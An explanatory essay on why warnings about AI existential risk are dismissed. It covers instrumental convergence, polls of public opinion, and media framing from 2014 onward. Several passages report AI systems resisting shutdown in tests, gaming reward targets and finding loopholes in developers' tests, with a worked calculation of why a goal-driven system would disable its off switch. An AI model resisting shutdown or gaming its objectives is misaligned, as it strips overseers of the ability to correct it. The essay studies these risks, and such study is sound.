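# Why warnings about AI risk are dismissed, and how the way they are communicated affects their credibility

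## What the warnings claim and what it means to dismiss them

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. It includes harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and biased decisions, and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Warnings of existential risk are older than the technology that now prompts them. In a 1951 radio address quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the mathematician Alan Turing suggested that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people do. He mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as one way to keep it subservient. In recent years pioneers of the field, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, have voiced the same worry in public. Many journalists, politicians and members of the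 public have disbelieved, ridiculed or ignored them. Some have rejected the researchers' argument, but others have rejected a different and much weaker one, so the researchers' argument needs to be explained first.

### The core argument

Developers do not write out the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. They train the system, adjusting it over many rounds so that it scores better on a measurable target. Problems start when the target does not match what the developers want. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the wider argument, collects several cases from the research literature in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In one, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In another, the target was sound, but the agent learned to pursue a stand-in for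 it. Researchers had trained it to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. The problem has persisted as systems have improved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), newer models have become better at finding loopholes in developers' tests.

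A simple agent that misbehaves does no harm if somebody can switch it off in time, but the warnings also claim that a more capable system may have reason to resist correction. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Steve Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot values only playing chess, which it can't do once it is turned off, so it would judge shutdown a very bad outcome and worth preventing. The same reasoning applies to resources, since more computing power or money helps with almost any task. The argument that very different goals give a system reason to seek the same means is called instrumental convergence. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the lecture, calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

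A small calculation shows why a system might disable its own off switch. Suppose the system will score 100 points if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off, in which case it scores nothing. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90 points. Now suppose that disabling the switch loses 2 points but removes any chance of shutdown, for a score of 98. A system that selects whichever action has the higher expected score will disable the switch. The calculation doesn't involve a survival instinct, fear or dislike of people, and it is the same whether the task is chess or laundry. Disabling the switch gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the points at stake, exceeds the points lost by disabling it, so with these figures any chance above 2% is enough.

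### What the argument assumes

The example assumes that the AI has a fixed goal, can predict how shutdown would affect that goal, and can interfere with the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a robot without the fixed goal. It tries to maximise value for a human but is uncertain what she values. Using the figures above, if the robot assigns a 90% chance that its plan is worth 100 to her and a 10% chance that it is worth −100, disabling the switch and going ahead has an expected value of 80, less the 2 for disabling, or 78. If she presses the switch only when the plan is bad, leaving it alone has an expected value of 90, because the bad cases now score zero, so the switch is useful to the robot. This depends on her pressing it at the right moments. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give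 the child control of the switch. Resistance to shutdown therefore depends on how a system treats its goal, and a different design could remove it. The model doesn't establish whether present training methods produce such a design.

Critics dispute that real systems meet the conditions. Thorstad observes that people don't always pursue things that would be useful for their goals. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system whose goals include respecting human preferences might not interfere with its off switch for similar reasons. He also notes that some philosophers doubt whether AI systems are well described as maximising goals.

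It is also a long way from a disabled switch to a catastrophe. Thorstad sets out a well-known version of the full argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which makes six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
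4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity is wholly disempowered.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Steps 3 and 4 depend heavily on instrumental convergence. Someone can accept the arithmetic about the switch and still reject the conclusion, for instance because a system would have to care very little about everything else to pursue power that far. Thorstad makes this objection most forcefully, and adds that current language models understand instructions far too well to repeat the tomato agent's mistake on a grand scale. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's statement about its conduct doesn't test that conduct. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence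 for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) advises regulators to prioritise tests of deceptive behaviour over self-reports. In that review, these tests gave the most robust evidence, while tests of what models know about themselves were hard to interpret because a model may have memorised the answers.

Behavioural tests have not settled the dispute. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the most comprehensive shutdown test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but left Grok 4 at 72%. Researchers at Google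 DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad sees this as a reason to word shutdown requests clearly, and thinks it falls well short of evidence that systems would resist when the stakes were catastrophic.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed a wider sample of 19 studies on eight properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy oneself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the evidence, which mostly points towards the danger but comes from artificial settings, and does not mean that the danger is unlikely. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation founded to steer technology away from extreme risks, so the modest verdict did not come from people hostile to the argument. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues warn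 that evidence of this kind may lag behind what the newest systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that expert opinion on how likely loss of control is still varies greatly. Doubting the argument is therefore not an elementary mistake, but treating it as absurd is harder to defend.

### "Robots will hate us"

Much of the ridicule is aimed at a different story, in which machines become conscious, turn evil and attack. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* reports that many AI researchers roll their eyes at articles that suggest this story with a headline about the rise of the robots above a picture of an armed metal monster.

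In the original argument, the danger comes from an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal, and the AI does not have to be conscious or evil. A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing, whether or not it has experiences. The Institute compares the danger to people flooding an anthill to build a dam, which they do without hating ants.

The retelling adds malice and an inner life, but it also drops the mistaken target, and this omission may do more damage. Malice would be easy to avoid, since no engineer plans to build a hateful machine. But careful, well-meaning engineers can give a machine a bad target by accident, as the tomato case shows on a small scale. A listener who has heard only the story about hatred can refute it correctly and think they have answered the researchers.

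The two versions are not always easy to separate. The pseudonymous essayist skluug argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that even the machine in the *Terminator* films attacks to protect itself, not out of hatred. Researchers have also sometimes used colourful language themselves. Omohundro told his audience in 2008 that the chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

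### Existential risk and present harms

Present harms are those that AI already causes or is close to causing, such as bias, fraud, misinformation and job loss. They differ from existential risk in scale and in the kind of evidence available. Fraud leaves victims and records to study, while the case that AI could cause human extinction has to rest on theory, experiments and smaller failures, because extinction can't be observed in advance. Uuk and colleagues caution that loss of control may therefore look less well supported than risks with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable.

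A range of cases lies between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some such situations could be grave without threatening humanity as a whole.

The distinction does not come down to dates either. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) stated that existential risk was worth working on even if human-level AI was not coming soon, because preparation could take a long time. A person may be very worried about losing a job to AI and give no thought to extinction, or the other way round, and answers to a poll question about "AI" in general will not show which worry they have.

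### Three forms of dismissal

People who dismiss the warnings do one of three things, and each calls for a different explanation.

Disbelief means judging the claim false. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody explicitly programs it to preserve itself. The worked example above responds directly to that view, but it does not refute other grounds for disbelief, such as Thorstad's. The word "dismissal" covers both careless and carefully reasoned disbelief.

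People who treat AI risk as a low priority accept the claim but don't care much about it. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, once compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Many took this for contempt. The Future of Life Institute says that Ng does care about AI safety, and that he puts nearer problems first because he expects very advanced AI to take longer. More proof that the danger is possible would do little to persuade someone with this view. An argument about timing might persuade them, and so might the Institute's comparison with home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire.

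Refusing to engage means not considering the argument. Someone who assumes that only luddites who know little about AI worry about it has no reason to keep listening, and never reaches the examples of the tomatoes or the switch. The Institute lists that assumption as a myth, and recalls that a conference audience in Puerto Rico laughed loudly when Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook, mentioned it.

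### Credibility

People who make the assumption about luddites judge the speaker before they judge the argument. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1950s under the name of credibility, which is how believable an audience finds a message or speaker. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* (Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, 2015) describes how Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is the audience's impression that a speaker is in a position to know, and trustworthiness is its impression that the speaker will honestly say what they know.

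In the classic experiment, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale students articles on four disputed topics and varied only the name at the end. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students had rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which only 1% had rated trustworthy. The students learned about the same number of facts either way, answering 84.0% of quiz questions correctly after the trusted sources and 81.5% after the distrusted ones. But their opinions shifted towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted, compared with 6.6% when it was distrusted.

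The main analysis included only 61 students, and the distrusted source was slightly more persuasive on one topic, the future of cinemas. The effect had also faded after a month, when the students tended to separate what they had read from who had written it. Even so, the experiment showed that an audience can understand a message and still discount it because of its source.

Hendriks and colleagues later divided trustworthiness further, finding that readers of a science blog judged its writer's expertise, integrity and benevolence as three related but distinct qualities. The distinction matters for AI because some of the people best placed to understand the technology also earn their living from it. A listener may consider the head of an AI company an expert and still question their motive for giving a warning.

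There are four competing explanations for why people dismiss warnings about AI risk. The first is that headlines, films and celebrities have discredited the argument before most people hear it, which best explains why some people refuse to engage with it. The second is that people misjudge dangers without precedent. This best explains why some people give the risk low priority, since someone can accept such a danger in principle and feel no urgency about it. The third is that scepticism is a fair judgement of the evidence, which best explains disbelief among people who know the argument well. The fourth is that interested parties promote disbelief or alarm, which best explains disbelief among people who adopt it from a source they trust without weighing the argument themselves.

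## What the public believes about AI risk

All four explanations assume that people dismiss the warnings, which was doubtful by the autumn of 2026, at least in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About two weeks later, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). The pollsters asked different questions, which probably explains the gap better than a change of opinion within two weeks. Neither question shows whether people think about the danger without being prompted.

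### What people name unprompted

Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans name AI as a possible cause of human extinction when the question doesn't mention it ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). Five times since December 2022, the Observatory has asked about 300 Americans to list three events, starting with the most probable, that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. It counts people as aware if any of their three answers is AI or something close to it, such as "robots" or "computers", but not "technology". The share counted as aware was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

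With 300 people per survey, the 10-point rise since December 2025 would have a margin of error of about 7 points if the samples were random, so the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. Awareness therefore probably did grow. The evidence is weaker for the Observatory's claim that this growth is speeding up, which the Observatory itself calls more speculative. Awareness rose 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025 and 10 points in the 8 months after it, but the margins of error are wide enough that the pace may not have changed.

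The samples weren't random either. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and Prolific's users may well come across AI more often than other Americans do. The Observatory admits that some respondents don't take the questions seriously, and that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself. The change over time is more informative, provided the mix of people on Prolific has stayed much the same.

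The Observatory's series is a reasonable guide to whether AI comes to mind as a threat to humanity, but a poor guide to whether people accept or understand the researchers' argument. Respondents have three lines to fill even if they think extinction is almost impossible, and they may use them all for better-known dangers. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let respondents pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. In the Observatory's series, someone who would put AI fourth counts as unaware, however worried they are, while someone who knows the danger only from the *Terminator* films counts as aware. Even with a generous coding rule, about two-thirds of its respondents in August 2026 didn't mention AI.

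### Four polls, four answers

Most pollsters name the danger and ask respondents to react to it. Four did so between mid-September and mid-October 2026, shortly after several prominent people in the industry called for a slowdown.

Public First, a London polling firm, asked for Politico how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the answers. YouGov's survey for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) measured worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac polled from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. Ipsos conducted the poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, and The Pulse of NH's reprint of ABC's report includes details of the method.

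| Poll | Dates (2026) | US adults | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate (17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% "moderate") |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
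| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 (about half that for some questions) | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |

Much of the gap between 73% and 33% comes from which answers each figure counts. Quinnipiac's figure includes people who were only "somewhat concerned", while ABC's excludes people who saw a risk but didn't call it high. Counting only the strongest answers gives 38% for Quinnipiac (very concerned), 37% for Politico (almost certain or significant) and 33% for ABC. The shares of people with little or no concern are also similar. Quinnipiac found that 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% of Politico's respondents saw a very small risk or none.

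Although the headline figures differ by up to 40 points, the answers are consistent with somewhat more than a third of Americans taking the danger very seriously, nearly a quarter rejecting it, and the rest falling in between or not knowing. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, because being very concerned about a risk is not the same as judging it to be significant, and the polls recruited their respondents in different ways.

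People also read the same words differently. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A respondent who thinks the chance is about 10% would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned. She might tell ABC that the risk was high, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction is enormous, or that it wasn't, because extinction probably won't happen. If asked whether extinction was *likely*, she should say no. The online magazine *The Argument* put the question in those terms to 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% called extinction because of AI likely. The other 73% could include many people as worried as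 Hubinger.

The answers a poll offers can affect the results on simpler questions too. In ABC's poll, 57% of Americans said that AI was bad for society and 42% that it was good, so almost everyone took a side. Three weeks earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one. The Straits Times reports that the other half were not sure or did not answer. The questions weren't identical, but a difference this large suggests that many people pick a side only when they have to.

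Support for stopping AI development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing development because AI was good enough and continuing it because of its benefits, and 48% chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. Advocates and opponents of a pause could therefore each quote an accurate figure that favors their side.

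### Which danger people have in mind

People who worry about extinction may not be worried about misalignment. Quinnipiac's question about survival doesn't specify how AI would threaten it, so the 73% includes anyone who fears a terrorist with an AI-designed virus. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The second answer is closer to the researchers' warning, but the question allowed only one choice, so people who chose misuse may fear both. CBS News found that most Americans worried about models acting on their own, and even more worried about people using models to harm others.

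An earlier survey suggests that many people did not accept a basic premise of the case for misalignment, that AI can do things nobody told it to do. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether they agreed that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed at least somewhat, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. Someone who believes the statement has little reason to fear an agent that pursues a goal nobody intended. But some people might have agreed only in the sense that a chatbot waits for a request, and a year of news about AI agents may have changed some minds since. Even so, the survey is a reason not to assume that people who worry about human survival accept the case for misalignment.

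In the same survey, 49% thought AI would be mostly or very risky for society, but only 24% thought it would be that risky for them personally. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so those who rated the risk to society high and the risk to themselves low were probably thinking of something else, such as other people's jobs, or hadn't thought through what extinction would mean for them.

### Belief without priority

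Extinction comes last among the dangers in ABC's poll. Respondents saw a high risk of the following:

- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the loss of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- greater economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

These are mainly judgements of how likely each harm is, so they don't show that people care least about extinction. A sensible person could think extinction much less likely than hacking and still consider it more important. Its place on the list may also have lowered its score, since extinction looks remote beside dangers that people have already read about in the news. YouGov found a similar order when it asked about technology in general, with 84% concerned about the effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy, and 41% that a technology would end the human race.

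Jain's report more directly measures salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs against others. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of the whole sample, 25% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but left it out of their top two. These voters made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction was likely.

His title says that these voters "don't care", which goes further than the figures. Two places leave little room for AI when it competes with the cost of living, health care and other election issues. Some voters may expect extinction only in the distant future, and others may see nothing they could do about it. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was jobs, including his own. He then brought up the *Terminator* films and added,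 "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A voter who thinks like this may believe the warning and find it frightening, but still have no reason to vote on it. Some of the 27% may also have never thought about extinction before they were asked, and may not have meant their answer very seriously. The poll results don't distinguish between these groups, and the 6% may be out of date because it predates the warnings of September.

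The public sounds much more determined when pollsters ask about policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In AP-NORC's October poll, reported by the Associated Press, 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents could rate any number of things as important.

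When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and responsibly and staying ahead of other countries, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead. CBS News found that most Americans also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both findings can be right if people want the United States to lead and also want AI developed safely. Neither shows how people would choose if a safety rule threatened the American lead, which is how opponents of regulation usually present the choice.

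Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, have provoked firmer opposition. In the ABC poll, 66% opposed building new ones in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. Residents can object to a data centre at a planning meeting, which gives them a clearer way to object than they have with the risk of extinction.

### What changed during 2026

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports two surveys, one of 1,330 adults in February and March and one of 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 people took part in both. Opposition to data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61%, well beyond the margin of error. Their general outlook hardly changed. The share who expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought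 the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The Center didn't ask about extinction, and its second survey ended on 19 July, so it can't show any reaction to later events that summer. Other polls suggest that general pessimism about AI stayed much the same even then. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September the figure was 53%. In Reuters/Ipsos polling, the share who saw a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September, which is within the margin of error of 3 points.

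Most Americans were already worried about increased use of AI in 2023. Lange and Rozen (2026), in *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*, report that the share rose from 68% that year to 73% in June 2026. If unprompted awareness of extinction did rise from 24% to 34% during 2026, the most likely explanation is that people who were already uneasy about AI began to connect it with extinction. There is less evidence that people who had been content with AI turned against it.

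### How firm the answers are

These polls all assume that respondents already had an opinion. People who have rarely thought about a subject may instead form an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which would explain why small changes in wording have such large effects. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on public attitudes, warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame their questions, whom they sample and when they ask.

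In its Annenberg surveys, the Center asked people twice, four months apart, about the expected impact of AI on the country. It found a correlation of 0.64 between their first and second answers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Many people had therefore changed their answer, but the overall result barely shifted because those who became gloomier roughly balanced those who became more hopeful. Some no doubt changed their minds for good reasons, while others probably gave a rough answer both times. Few people have thought as much about extinction as about AI in general, so their answers on extinction may be even less stable.

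Careless answers also inflate the figures for unusual beliefs. If 10% of respondents answer a two-option question at random, half of them will tick "likely", so 5% of the sample will appear to expect human extinction even if nobody does. Five points is small beside Quinnipiac's 73%, but it is almost a fifth of the 27% in *The Argument*'s poll. The Observatory's method is less vulnerable to this error because a careless respondent is unlikely to write "AI" on a blank line.

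Some people don't take a side in surveys about AI. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 22% of respondents didn't know how to answer Politico's question about a pause. Eom and colleagues found that 37% neither agreed nor disagreed that creating AI was a matter of right and wrong. A headline that reports only the more common view leaves these people out.

These problems limit what a single percentage can prove. The polls are still useful, because different firms asking different questions have found that roughly the same share of people reject the danger outright. For most Americans to be laughing at the idea, the polls would need to have much larger errors than these, all in the same direction.

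### Experts and other countries

Comparing the public with experts would help show whether the public is unusually complacent, but the evidence is limited. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* covers 12 human capacities, such as social and emotional intelligence. In July 2025 the public expected AI to do more harm than good to all of them. Americans were more pessimistic than the several hundred experts who had considered the same list, and were more likely to say they didn't know. These results don't suggest complacency, though they have no direct bearing on extinction. Experts disagree too widely about loss of control for a similar comparison to be useful there.

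The American results of autumn 2026 may not be typical of other countries. In a January 2025 review, Dreksler and colleagues found that people in Britain, like those in the United States, may be more concerned than optimistic about the effects of AI, although surveys differ. People in China and India are often more positive. Dreksler and colleagues concentrate on North America and Europe, and describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented in the research. People can have high hopes for AI and still fear that it will cause extinction, so the optimism of Chinese and Indian respondents doesn't show that they would dismiss the warnings.

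### Which forms of dismissal the polls support

Polls show that only a minority of Americans in late 2026, somewhere between a fifth and a quarter of adults, disbelieve the warnings outright. These polls can't show how many of that minority have weighed the evidence and how many are guessing. Disbelief also follows party lines less closely than politicians' statements might suggest. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as ABC News notes, yet 60% of his 2024 voters told Politico's pollsters that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 70% of those who voted for his Democratic opponent, Kamala Harris.

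There is much better evidence that the public gives AI risk low priority. The clearest is that a quarter of voters expected extinction but didn't place AI among their top two issues. Many people also fail to mention AI when asked what might end humanity, which is consistent with low priority. The main doubt is how much of this reflects indifference and how much reflects helplessness or a hasty answer.

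Refusal to engage is the hardest form of dismissal to detect, because people who have never considered the argument can answer a poll as easily as people who have studied it. By July 2026, 24% of Annenberg's respondents had still heard little or nothing about AI of any kind. They could hardly have rejected an argument about misalignment, and many had probably never heard one. But in September, 69% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Most Americans had by then heard about the warning, though the polls don't show how many had heard the reasons for it.

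## The view that headlines, films and celebrities discredit the argument

For much of the past decade, people who had heard about a warning but not the reasons for it could judge only a headline, a famous name and often a picture of a robot. People who hold this view think that audiences reject the headline and the robot without ever reaching the argument. In a passage that skluug quotes from a 2021 podcast, Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, says that work on AI risk has been "sort of damaged" by films in which robots come to loathe humanity, because anyone with those films in mind will find the subject ridiculous.

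On this view, the argument loses credibility in small steps, even if nobody lies or is careless. A researcher argues that a system trained towards a slightly wrong target could do great harm and resist correction. That takes several minutes to explain, but a reporter has room for only a sentence. The most quotable sentence usually describes how bad the outcome would be and leaves out how it would come about. Nobody can photograph a misaligned goal, so the picture editor illustrates the story with a robot from a film. The reader recognises the robot, remembers that the film was made up, and assumes that the claim was too.

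If this view is right, ridicule is poor evidence about the quality of the argument. Better technical proof wouldn't reduce the ridicule, because people who refuse to engage wouldn't read the proof. The view also gives more reason for hope than competing explanations, since researchers and journalists could change how they present the danger much more easily than anyone could change human psychology.

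### The warnings of 2014

Some of the scientists who spoke up in 2014 expected this reaction. That May, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Stephen Hawking*, an opinion piece for *The Independent*, that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, and that doing so could be "our worst mistake in history". The piece used *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, as its starting point. The headline named the film and Hawking, a physicist, but left out Stuart Russell, the only AI researcher among the four authors.

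In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book-length case for existential risk from AI, to his Twitter followers. He added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Musk wrote about AI, but Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, put robots in the headline, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* said that Bostrom's book "involves a robot uprising". The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* conceded that the tweet would be easy to dismiss as the product of too much science fiction, but gave Musk's prominence as a reason to take notice.

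In his tweet, Musk described how large the danger might be but not what would cause it. His comparison with nuclear weapons is also slightly misleading, because a nuclear weapon kills people when somebody decides to use it, whereas the researchers are warning about a system that does harm nobody intended. He did direct people to a book that explains the difference, though probably few of them read it.

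In October, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked Musk whether he planned to go into AI. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* reports his answer. He guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat, and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps international. He then said that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and recalled the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon.

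The headlines quoted Musk's remark about the demon but left out what he said about regulation. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported the remark soberly for *Time*, while HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* explained that Musk meant "Skynet-level AI", after the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* said he wanted oversight to stop machines "enslaving humanity", although he doesn't mention enslavement in the transcript. Musk's audience was thinking of films too. The next question was about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Musk replied that HAL would be a puppy dog by comparison.

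The demon metaphor captures only part of the argument. In these stories, the man wrongly believes he can control what he has summoned, which is close to the researchers' worry that people may be unable to correct an AI system. But a demon is evil before anyone summons it, so the metaphor adds malice to the argument and leaves out the concern that a system might pursue the wrong goal.

Hawking gave his warning in December, when he was asked about new software that helped him to communicate. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He gave more of a reason than Musk had, saying that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". This explains how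 a machine might become more capable than people, but not why it would then harm them. The missing step is instrumental convergence, which means that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would still have a reason to take resources that people need.

News coverage of Stephen Hawking's warning about AI invoked films and robots. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) described his scenario as "like that envisaged in the "Terminator" movies", though the comparison does not appear in its quotations from him. City AM's *Stephen Hawking* began with "the robot revolution", and even the BBC put "Rise of the robots" above part of its report.

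So reporters did add robots and slavery to what the two men had said. But the remarks that made the news were only a tweet and two short spoken answers. Neither man mentioned a mistaken target in them, so an accurate report would have left it out too.

### A mild letter and its coverage

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015 is a better test of the press, because this time the source was worded carefully. It called for research into how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Live Science used that phrase under a much more alarming headline, *Don't Let Artificial Intelligence Take Over, Top Scientists Warn*. Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015) illustrated the story with Terminator, and The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) added the line "*Cough* Don't enslave us *cough*".

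Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused reporters of lying. It said they had interviewed nobody who worked on the Institute's letter and had reused old quotations from Musk and Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist and contributor to the letter, told the magazine that the popular press always went for the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over, which was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the Institute's founders, was alarmed that the coverage was almost entirely about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

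The magazine then had to add its own correction. Musk gave the Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, and the writer admitted underplaying the Institute's interest in superintelligence. Reporters had exaggerated the letter, but they hadn't invented the concern behind it. A reader who believed the debunking would have been as misinformed as one who believed the headlines, and would have had more reason to ignore the next warning.

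### Three headlines and what happened

Later stories concerned experiments, or what people took for experiments, so it is possible to compare the headline with the event.

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about chatbots that bargained over how to share books, hats and balls. The bots learned from human negotiations and practised against each other, scoring points for the items they won. The score didn't depend on using proper English, and in some runs the bots drifted into repetitive shorthand, such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language intelligible. About six weeks later, news sites around the world reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some added that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra,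 one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and pointed out that researchers stop and adjust experiments all the time.

The researchers had rewarded the bots for good deals but had forgotten to reward them for using English, so the bots negotiated good deals but in poor English. This would have been a good introduction to the problem of mistaken targets, but the headlines left it out and implied that the bots were hiding something.

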